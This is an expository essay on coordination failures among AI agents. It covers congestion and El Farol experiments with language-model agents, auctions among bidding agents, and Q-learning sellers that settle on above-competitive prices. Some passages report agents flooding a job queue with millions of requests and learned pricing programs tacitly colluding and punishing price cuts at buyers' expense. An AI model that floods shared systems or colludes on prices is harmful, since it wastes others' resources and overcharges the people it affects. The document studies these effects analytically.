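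However, improving every agent in the same way can fail. In further runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning on day 31 with the previous day's travel times. That morning, between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier, and the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes. The average fell to between 67 and 74 minutes over days 36 to 50.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes when none were warned, 65 when five were and 95 when all were. About 70% of agents that see travel times take the emptier road, compared with about 4% of those that read the warning, so a suitable mix of the two splits more evenly between the roads than either group alone.

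### Other models, and people

The warning also made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their average trips, and neither model's agents locked onto one road. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 at low effort and 74.7 at medium effort. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without it, Luna's agents did not lock onto one road, but at the default reasoning setting they did so even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92.4 minutes with the tip alone.

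The exact figure of 95 minutes therefore applies only to one model and one prompt. One rewording of the warning lowered it to 83 minutes. Every prompt also asked the agents to consider other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged them to second-guess each other.

The researchers then recruited 240 people, in twelve groups of 20, and paid them a bonus for short trips. They averaged 62.0 minutes when given the travel times and 61.8 when given the tip and the warning. Both are almost exactly what a group of 20 would average by tossing coins. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and the warning.

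Some people usually followed the tip, others usually went against it, and most kept the same habit in both halves of the game. Overall, people chose the emptier road 51% of the time. Of 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the emptier road on fewer than a tenth of the days. The differences among people are a plausible explanation for why their roads stayed balanced, but the experiment can't prove it.

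In another 24 groups, people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and all of them received the tip and the warning. The average trip times, in minutes, were as follows.

| Group | People | Agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents they did so 91% of the time. They could hardly have helped the agents more than that. If 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents' trips last 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people's last 40. The group average of 71 minutes is much better than the 96 of an all-agent group, but the agents bear nearly all of the remaining cost. If they had been driving real users, those users would have spent almost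 twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. (The groups with more people tended to fill up first, so the comparison between rows is less secure than the one between people and agents in the same group.)

### Copies that try to differ

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can lower social welfare even when the shared algorithm is the best one available to each user, because users then make the same errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that their result concerns one-off decisions, and that in markets the errors can also build up as agents react to conditions they have jointly created.

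Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how similar language models' choices are. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a month and so on. When the instructions asked only for a valid answer, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time, and two people agreed 14% of the time. When the reward depended on giving a different answer from the other player, agreement fell to 27% for copies and about 4% for people. Two different models agreed 9% of the time.

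So the copies did respond to the incentive. They often wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer was best, but they chose the same answer as each other far more often than people did. If two users run the same deterministic algorithm on the same prompt, the answers always match and neither user ever gets the reward. Picking at random from n answers succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n whatever the other player does. Two agents can therefore avoid matching if they are different enough or if they can randomise. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, reduced agreement, but people did better than models did even at the extreme settings.

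Agents can collide this way in ordinary work too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of development the same name.

### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur posed a well-known version of this problem in 1994, based on a bar in Santa Fe. In the usual set-up, which *Shedding light on El Farol* analyses, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't overcrowded. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that a forecast shared by most customers turns out wrong, because they fill the bar when they expect a quiet night and leave it empty when they expect a crowd.

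Any outcome in which exactly 60 people go is an equilibrium, because nobody at home would gain by becoming the 61st. But identical customers with identical information have no way to decide which 60 should go. They could each go with probability 0.6, which would bring 60 people on average, although the bar would still be too full on a little under half of nights.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents each decide whether to request a unit of a resource with only one or two units available. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was not. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had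 decided by a fair coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

Mori and Johnson concede that their runs also differed in other respects, including the personalities assigned in the prompts, so model size may not explain the whole gap. Personality alone had a large effect. In groups of three with one unit available, agents described as optimists overloaded the resource 89% of the time, while those described as risk-averse did so 25% of the time. A low overload rate does not guarantee a good outcome, since agents that never ask for anything cause no overload but leave everything unused. Three of the most cautious agents went 100 rounds without getting a unit.

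Letting agents talk to each other does not necessarily prevent crowding either. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), as summarised by Mori and Johnson, 20 agents that could communicate formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

### When diversity seems to hurt

Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that whether mixing models to make agents less similar reduces crowding depends on the capacity-to-population ratio, the number of units divided by the number of agents. He used seven agents built on very small models from three families. Each model forecast the next round's demand from recent demand, and a program turned the forecast into a probability of requesting a unit. In some populations the agents also learned how far to follow or oppose their forecasts,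 and in one they sorted themselves into groups with similar tendencies.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, populations of diverse agents that learned overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. When it could serve well over half, they almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should install identical, cheap software in all the cars, but that with five stations it should prefer diverse models that learn.

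The advice about identical software is consistent with the experiments on copies, because the harm comes from correlation between the agents' choices. Agents in the simplest population did not share a forecast. Each tossed its own independent coin, weighted so that expected demand equalled capacity, which the agents in the other populations never saw. Identical software can therefore do well if each copy randomises separately. The identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all when the resource was scarce. Making the learners diverse reduced the overload, though diverse software can still do badly if its choices move together.

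Demand swings more when agents act together in larger groups. Suppose each of seven agents requests a unit half the time. If they choose independently, the variance of demand is 7 × 1/4 = 1.75. If all seven make the same choice, it is 7²/4 = 12.25. With two groups of three and one agent on its own, all independent of one another, it is (3² + 3² + 1²)/4 = 4.75. Johnson uses this kind of calculation to explain why, with two units for seven agents, overload was 11.9 percentage points lower among learners that sorted into groups than among diverse learners that did not sort themselves.

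Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, but only in this game and with models far weaker than current ones. Mori and Johnson's comparison of model sizes does not test the rule, because it used four agents and two units, a ratio of exactly 0.5 units per agent.

### A recovered server and a private number

Shared information can cause crowding even when it is correct and useful. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A was down for two rounds and could then process six jobs a round. Server B could process two jobs a round throughout. Jobs expired after the fourth round. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it listed A as unavailable until the end.

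An agent first had to find out that A was working again. In one test, the agents with unfinished jobs had so far experienced only rejections at B. When their prompt didn't explain that A might recover, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's tried A.

To see what happens after the discovery, the researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a record of a successful request at A. Nearly all the agents running Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, which processed six jobs while B stood idle. Together, the two servers could have finished eight. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many jobs to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 on average.

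Like 47 drivers on one road, nine agents all sending their jobs to A is not an equilibrium, because each has a 6/9 chance of success there and would be certain to succeed by switching to B. If the agents chose independently, all with the same probability of picking A, the group could finish at most 7.40 jobs on average, which it would reach at a probability of 0.74. Luna and Haiku still crowded A when they were told in their prompts that nine agents were competing.

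A random number in the prompt, with no instruction on how to use it, did help some models. The researchers compared three conditions: no number, the same number for all nine agents in a group, and a different number for each agent. The second and third conditions used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. The average number of jobs finished in the final round, out of a possible eight, was as follows.

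| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol's agents chose A about equally often whether their numbers matched or differed (160 and 158 times out of 216). But when the numbers matched, agents in the same group tended to choose the same server, and seven of the 24 groups sent most of their jobs to the smaller one. Haiku's agents didn't use the numbers until the prompt included a rule for doing so. A rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and let the others choose raised Haiku's average from 6.00 finished jobs to 7.33. When the rule also sent the others to A, Haiku and Sol each averaged 7.46. Some capacity was still wasted because the count of low numbers varied from group to group, so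 finishing all eight jobs reliably would require someone to assign the jobs.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests how models use such numbers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents tried to have a third of their members take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share that took part and 1/3. If each agent independently takes part with probability 1/3, the expected loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or about 0.056. If all four always make the same choice, still taking part with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222, which is worse than the 0.111 if nobody ever takes part.

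When each agent saw its own random identifier, the losses for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to what independent choices would produce. Their agents seemed to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. When all four agents in a group saw the same identifier, about 90% of the groups were unanimous and the loss was around 0.2. When the agents were also told to choose at random, independently of the others, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

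Unique identifiers can still be too similar. Some common types begin with their creation time, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits. These digits put all of them in the lowest third, and more than 90% of the agents took part. Giving each agent a random number was more reliable. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when their number was below 1/3.

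Users have a reason to adopt this remedy when the crowded outcome isn't an equilibrium. If the nine agents in the server experiment had known the capacities and the number of competitors, it would have been an equilibrium for each to choose A with a probability of 0.81. They would then have finished 7.29 jobs on average, slightly fewer than 7.40, and no user would have gained by overriding an agent's random choice. Randomizing would not help on Braess's network, because a user whose agent always took the link would still have the shortest trip.

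### A flooded queue

In some queues, agents choose how often to send requests as well as where to send them. Anthropic let agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one in 20,500.

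Anthropic attributes this failure to agents behaving alike. But an agent that sends requests more often may also be more likely to get the next free slot, while the load it adds slows everyone's jobs. In that case flooding the queue could be an equilibrium, and a limit or a charge on requests would help more than random numbers. The totals from one run cannot show whether similar behavior or this incentive mattered more. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on protocols, and expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. If frequent requests do win slots, each agent would also have a reason to break any limit agreed on there.

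## AI agents bidding for work in first-price auctions

A charge on requests might have reduced congestion in the queue. In an auction, the agents' own bids set the charge, and their self-interest can then do very little harm to the overall outcome. Shubhendu Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research analyse such a market in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. A user sends a prompt to a platform, and AI agents bid for the right to answer it. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. For example, the platform might pay the reward when the user gives a thumbs up, or when code passes tests.

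An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus its cost of answering. If it expects 90p and spends 10p on computing, its value is 80p, and winning with a bid of 60p earns it 20p on average. The bid only moves money from the agent to the platform, so the agents' profits and the platform's revenue add up to the winner's value. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what the answer is worth to them, so users neither gain nor lose. Welfare is therefore highest when the agent with the highest value wins, whatever it pays.

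In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and an agent can do no better than bid its true value. But bidders have to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly. A first-price auction removes that need because the winner pays its own bid.

### How the less suitable agent can win

An agent would gain nothing if it won by bidding its full value, so it bids less, which is called bid shading. Suppose two agents each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £1, and each knows only its own. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows that both bid half their value at equilibrium, where each agent's rule for turning values into bids is the best reply, on average, to the other's rule. Both shade by the same proportion, so the agent with the higher value still wins.

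Agents that differ may shade their bids by different proportions. In an example from the economist William Vickrey, agent A's value lies between 0 and £1, and agent B's between 0 and £2. If A's value for a prompt is £1 and B's is £1.50, then at equilibrium A bids 66.7p and B bids 56.8p. A wins, and welfare is 50p lower than if B had won.

B earns more on average by bidding 56.8p and sometimes losing than by bidding enough to win every time. If it bid 66.7p, the most that A ever bids, it would always win and make 83.3p. At 56.8p it wins only 91.5% of the time but makes 93.2p when it does, which averages 85.2p. A faces the stronger rival, so it has to bid closer to its value.

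### A guarantee of one half

Equilibria are hard to calculate once the bidders differ, but Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos give a short proof that welfare at any equilibrium is at least half the optimum. Let V be the highest value among the agents and p the winning bid at equilibrium. Suppose an agent with value v considers bidding v/2 instead of its usual bid. If it wins, its profit is v/2. If it loses, somebody else has bid at least v/2, so p is at least v/2. In both cases,

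profit from bidding half ≥ v/2 − p,

and the profit is never negative. Now add up these profits over all the agents, with each one considering the switch on its own. The agent with the highest value would make at least V/2 − p, and the others at least zero, so the sum is at least V/2 − p.

At equilibrium, no agent gains on average by switching. The agents' actual profits therefore add up, on average, to at least the average of V/2 − p. Adding the winning bid p to both sides turns total profit into welfare:

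average welfare ≥ ½ × average V.

An agent can bid half its value without knowing anything about its rivals. This makes the proof a smoothness argument, like those for road traffic, so the bound also covers no-regret learners.

The bound improves if the agent draws its alternative bid t at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)·v, with probability density 1/(v − t), where e is about 2.718. If the highest rival bid is r, the agent wins when t is above r and then makes v − t. This profit times the density is 1, so the expected profit is at least (1 − 1/e)·v − r. The rest of the proof is the same, and the guarantee rises from one half to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) established this figure. No higher guarantee is possible if the agents' values may be correlated, for example because a hard prompt lowers all of them.

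Jin and Lu (2022) proved in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* that if the values are independent, the guarantee is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. In the worst case, one agent always has a value of 1 and competes with a crowd of weaker agents, each of which has little effect alone. Jin and Lu also describe a milder case with a single weaker rival, whose value is between 0 and 1. At one equilibrium, the rival wins 55% of the time when its value is 0.75. But the average loss over all the rival's possible values is about 3.7%, because the rival wins mostly when its value is close to 1.

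### Competitive floors

The 63.2% guarantee must hold even in markets where one agent is far better than the rest. Competition may be closer in markets for AI services, partly because developers distil strong models into cheaper ones that perform similarly. Trivedi and colleagues show how much the guarantee improves when competition is closer.

Let M be the average, over prompts, of the highest value. Suppose at least two agents always have values of at least αM, where α is between 0 and 1. Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor. At equilibrium the winning bid cannot be below the floor, because a losing agent with a value above it would gain by bidding a little more. Agents are assumed never to bid above their values, so the winner's value is at least αM too. Of the remaining (1 − α)M, the auction secures at least a share of 1 − 1/e, by much the same argument as before. The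 guaranteed share of optimal welfare is therefore

α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/e) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e.

For α = 0.5, this is 0.632 + 0.184 = 0.816, or about 82%. For α = 0.9, it is 96%.

On an unusual prompt, though, only one agent may be any good. Agents that expect to be unopposed now and then will shade more. If at least m agents clear the floor with probability 1 − ε, the guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α·(1/e − S), with S = [ε^(m−1) · (m − (m − 1)·ε)]^(1/m),

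and it stays at 63.2% if S is larger than 1/e. With two agents, the penalty S grows quickly. If α = 0.5 and the floor fails on 1% of prompts, the guarantee drops from 82% to about 75%. Once it fails on just over 7%, the floor adds nothing, whatever α is.

More competitors restore much of the loss. For α = 0.9, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Floor fails on | 2 agents | 4 agents | 16 agents |
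|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of prompts | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| 5% | 68% | 83% | 90% |
| 10% | 63% | 74% | 84% |

When the winning bid is low, every losing agent above the floor has a reason to raise its bid, so a low price is harder to sustain with sixteen such agents than with two. The table's columns assume that sixteen agents are as likely to all be above the floor as two are. Adding weak agents to a market would not move the market to a column further right.

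### A simulated market of 110 models

*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Trivedi et al., 2026) tested these bounds on EmbedLLM, a dataset that records whether each of 112 open-source language models correctly answered each of 36,054 benchmark questions. The test excluded two models of unknown size. A model's value for a prompt was its chance of answering correctly, estimated from the 16 most similar prompts, minus a cost proportional to its size. With a correct answer worth 1, the cost for a model with about 7 billion parameters was just under 0.008 per prompt.

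The researchers sorted the prompts into 20 clusters, and a program, rather than the models, computed the bids for each cluster. It assumed that a bidder knew the cluster, its own value, and how its rivals' values and bids were distributed. All bidders started by bidding their true values, and the program repeatedly moved each bidder's bids towards its best reply until the bids settled.

A market can have several equilibria, so the researchers computed a typical one and an adversarial one. In the typical case, each bidder moved towards its most profitable bid. In the adversarial case, each bidder considered only bids that earned at least 95% of its best possible profit and chose the one that reduced welfare most. The table shows welfare, as a share of the optimum, for both equilibria and for simpler ways of assigning prompts. The last column gives each method's result on the cluster where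 it did worst.

| Method | All prompts | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The floor formula guarantees 79.9% for this market, so the actual loss was far smaller than the bound allows. The auction beat the cluster assignment because a specialist could outbid the cluster's best model on prompts where that model was weak. The comparison favored the auction, though, because each bidder knew its value for the individual prompt, while the cluster assignment used only averages.

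In smaller markets, a second strong competitor made a large difference to welfare. The researchers compared groups of four models with almost the same optimal welfare. Among four similar chat models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3%, but the adversarial equilibrium lost only 0.4% of welfare, because shading does no harm if everyone does it to a similar degree. With one strong generalist and three weak or specialised models, the winner shaded by 29.1% and the loss was 5.1%. With two generalists and two weak models, the loss was 0.8%.

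A platform can add the missing competitor by entering its own model and committing to bid its true value. In simulated markets with the strongest model and five random rivals, welfare in the worst 0.1% of markets at the adversarial equilibrium rose from 94% to 96% of the optimum as the platform's model moved into the top half of the ranking.

A second possible reason for the small losses is that the models' values were close to independent once the prompt was known. The prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value raised this by only 5 percentage points on average. Trivedi and colleagues concede that their method favours this result, because they averaged every model's value over the same neighbouring prompts. Their program may also have missed worse equilibria, since it always started from truthful bids.

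### Where the guarantee stops

An agent must know its value to shade its bid sensibly, and language models judge theirs poorly. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 software tasks. All six solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. The median forecast of their token use was a fiftieth of the true number. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on single-step coding tasks. An auction among such agents may pick the most overconfident one, adding to any loss from shading.

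The reward also has to measure quality correctly and be the agent's only source of income. Suppose one agent's answer is worth £1 and another's is worth 80p, but an advertiser pays the second agent 30p for mentioning a product. The job is then worth £1.10 to the second agent, which can win even if neither agent shades its bid. Trivedi and colleagues exclude such side payments. Their welfare measure also leaves out anyone outside the transaction, so if a user requests a fraudulent email, a perfectly efficient auction gives the job to the agent that offers the most effective deception for the money.

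The guarantee applies to separate auctions, in which a low price only shifts money from the platform to the winner. In a chain of auctions, low prices can stop the work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that each buy a half-finished task, work on it, and auction it to the next agent. When a step had only one possible buyer, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. The agents before it could not cover their costs and dropped out, which left other steps with a single buyer, until the whole market failed. With several competing agents at each step, value flowed back along the chain and the market recovered.

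Results also depended on how the agents learned to bid. In a market for answering research questions, agents completed 73.4% of tasks with one learning method and 40.0% with another, compared with 48.4% for a single agent running the same language model. Gemp and colleagues assume that each bidder considers only its current transaction, and they leave collusion to future work.

The assumption that bidders do not coordinate is least safe when they bid against each other repeatedly. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had Q-learners compete in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each of them. The average bid fell to 0.24, although competition should have pushed bids close to 1. In second-price auctions, the bids stayed competitive.

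Welfare did not fall, because both bidders valued the item equally and one of them always won it. The seller lost most of its revenue, but a price of anarchy based on total welfare does not measure that loss. No-regret learners can also reduce revenue much more than welfare. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) proves that, for a single item with known values, if such learners never bid above their values, welfare is at least 81% of the optimum, but revenue can be as low as 26% of the second-highest value.

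Announcing the winning bid after each auction can make Q-learners compete again, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that the evidence against first-price auctions comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main bidding systems on large auction platforms work out how to spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

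## Reinforcement learners that price above the competitive level

In repeated first-price auctions, Q-learners bid far below the competitive level, at the seller's expense. When Q-learners set prices instead, buyers can lose, because the simulated sellers often end up charging high prices. Researchers disagree about why. The sellers may have learned to punish each other for undercutting, or they may never have discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

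### From one round to many

Suppose two sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to supply. At a price of p, between 0 and 1, buyers want 1 − p units in total. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Whenever both sellers charge the same positive price, either can roughly double its sales by charging slightly less. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to charge zero, which equals their cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

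A monopolist would charge 1/2, which maximises its profit, p(1 − p), at 1/4. Two sellers that both charged 1/2 would earn 1/8 each, but in a single round either one would earn more by undercutting the other.

If they meet again and again, each could follow this rule: charge 1/2 as long as both sellers have always done so, and charge zero forever after anything else. Game theorists call it a grim trigger strategy. Whether it deters undercutting depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value now of £1 earned in the next round. A seller that keeps to the rule earns

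1/8 + δ/8 + δ²/8 + … = (1/8)/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts very slightly earns almost 1/4 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the rule earns at least as much if (1/8)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/4, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because a seller whose rival charges zero forever can't earn anything at any price. With n sellers, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten sellers.

Firms that change prices frequently are usually patient enough to meet this condition. At an interest rate of 10% a year, for example, the discount factor for one day is about 0.9997. But the firms still have to arrive at such a rule without discussing it.

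The sellers could also reach a very different outcome, because charging zero in every round remains an equilibrium and the same threat can sustain any price between zero and 1/2. At δ = 0.95, it can even sustain a price of 0.97, at which the sellers earn little. *How language model agents reshape price competition* points out that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes sellers can sustain, but not which one a particular learning process will reach.

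### Who pays for a high price

Buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to the buyers minus what they pay. In the example with demand 1 − p, the two prices divide the gains as follows.

| Price | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (competition) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Monopoly pricing leaves 3/4 of total welfare but only 1/4 of the buyers' surplus. Buyers lose 3/8 in surplus. Sellers gain 1/4 as profit, and the other 1/8 is lost because buyers who value the good at less than 1/2 go without it.

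As in the map game, the loss depends on whose welfare is counted. Total welfare falls by 25%, while buyers lose 75% of theirs. The total understates the harm to buyers even more when a higher price barely reduces how much they buy, because nearly everything they lose then goes to the sellers.

The price of anarchy is also of little use here because it is based on the worst equilibrium, which is a poor guide to what learning sellers will do. At δ = 0.95, the equilibria of the repeated game include both a price of zero, which is optimal, and a price of 0.97, which leaves less than 6% of the maximum welfare. Researchers instead measure where the sellers' profits fall between the competitive and monopoly levels.

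### Two learners and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The two products are similar but not identical, so a small price difference shifts only some of the buyers. Seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

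units, and the formula for seller 2 is the same with the prices swapped. The 2 stands for the products' quality and the 0.25 for how different they are. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying neither. Each unit costs 1 to supply.

In the one-shot equilibrium, each seller charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 a round. At the joint monopoly price of about 1.92, each would earn 0.337. A seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.412 that round. If the sellers punish undercutting by returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, they can sustain the monopoly price when the discount factor δ is at least (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4, which is well below the 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used.

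Each seller chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each combination of a situation and a price, it stored an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. The whole table had 3,375 entries. After each round the seller updated a single entry, the one for the price p it had just charged in situation s:

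new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · (profit + δ · highest Q in the next situation).

Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 6.20. With a learning rate α of 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. This is the Q-learning method that the agents on Braess's network used, with a memory and a value for future profit added.

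The sellers began by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices then fell as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds. In the main experiment, β was four millionths, so the share was 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. When not choosing at random, a seller charged the price with the highest estimate. A run ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs met this condition, taking between 400,000 and several million rounds.

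The profit gain is

(average profit − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223),

so 0 corresponds to the one-shot equilibrium and 1 to joint monopoly. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 throughout, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so a steady price of about 1.77, roughly two-thirds of the way to monopoly, is enough for a gain of 0.85. In 64% of runs, both prices stayed constant at the end. In the others they cycled, most often between two values.

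Profits fell in the cases where collusion should be impossible. Sellers without a memory, which cannot punish anybody, had only a small profit gain. With δ at 0.35, the gain was 0.16, of which the spacing of the allowed prices alone could account for 0.12. (It rose slightly as δ fell further, apparently because δ also affects how fast the sellers learn.)

The gain fell with more sellers but was still 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, whereas older laboratory experiments rarely found tacit collusion among three people and almost never among four. Random changes in demand lowered the gain to between 0.70 and 0.80. A firm that entered and left the market at random lowered it more, to below 0.60.

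### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the sellers deter each other from undercutting, since a high profit gain does not establish this. They took pairs that had finished learning and made one seller cut its price for one round, to whatever level earned it the most in that round. Both sellers then went back to following their learned rules.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival usually cut its own in the next round. In pairs that started at 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The first seller also kept its price low, although it was free to raise it again. Over the next five to seven rounds, both prices climbed back to where they had been. In more than 95% of cases, the first seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut, and its discounted profit typically fell by 3% to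 4%.

None of the pairs learned a grim trigger strategy, which punishes any price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that, while sellers are still trying random prices, one of them would soon set off the punishment and trap both at low prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) similarly argues that a pricing rule needs a way to return to the high price, because real competitors may experiment or make mistakes.

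Two further results persuaded Calvano and colleagues that this was punishment. First, after a small forced price cut, both sellers went below the cut price before raising their prices again, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their resting point. Second, in about half the runs, each seller's rule was a best reply to the other's in every situation that arose in normal play. The average shortfall from a best reply was 0.2%.

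### Sellers that move in turn

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that take turns setting prices. Each seller's price stays fixed for two rounds, and its rival changes price in between. Each seller considers only its rival's current price, so with 15 possible prices it would have 15 situations to learn about, instead of the 225 possible pairs of prices.

Klein's sellers also ended up pricing above the competitive level, although the result depended on how many prices they could choose from. Calvano and colleagues doubt that Klein's setting, in which sellers commit to leaving a price in place, suits online markets, because software can change a price at any moment. They add that the commitment may make coordination easier.

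### Eight years of practice

With mid-range learning and exploration rates, the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and they would charge random prices for much of that time. The simulations measure only the final prices, so they leave out the profit a real firm would lose while exploring. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls such exploration a "costless pre-game".

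Q-learning is slow partly because it updates one table entry at a time. It is also slow because a seller cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). Random prices do not respond to the seller's own prices, so the rival never retaliates against undercutting. Sellers can start learning to collude only as random choices become rare.

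Calvano and colleagues give two answers to the objection that learning takes too long. Profits start to rise long before the sellers' strategies settle, and firms could do much of the training before they deploy the software. To test how much such training helps, the researchers paired each trained seller with one it had not trained against. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, which would still be months at five minutes a round.

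*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that some more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices much faster in the same simulated market, with each seller's rule a best reply to the other's, though only in some runs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* notes that a firm could also skip the learning and program a punishing rule directly.

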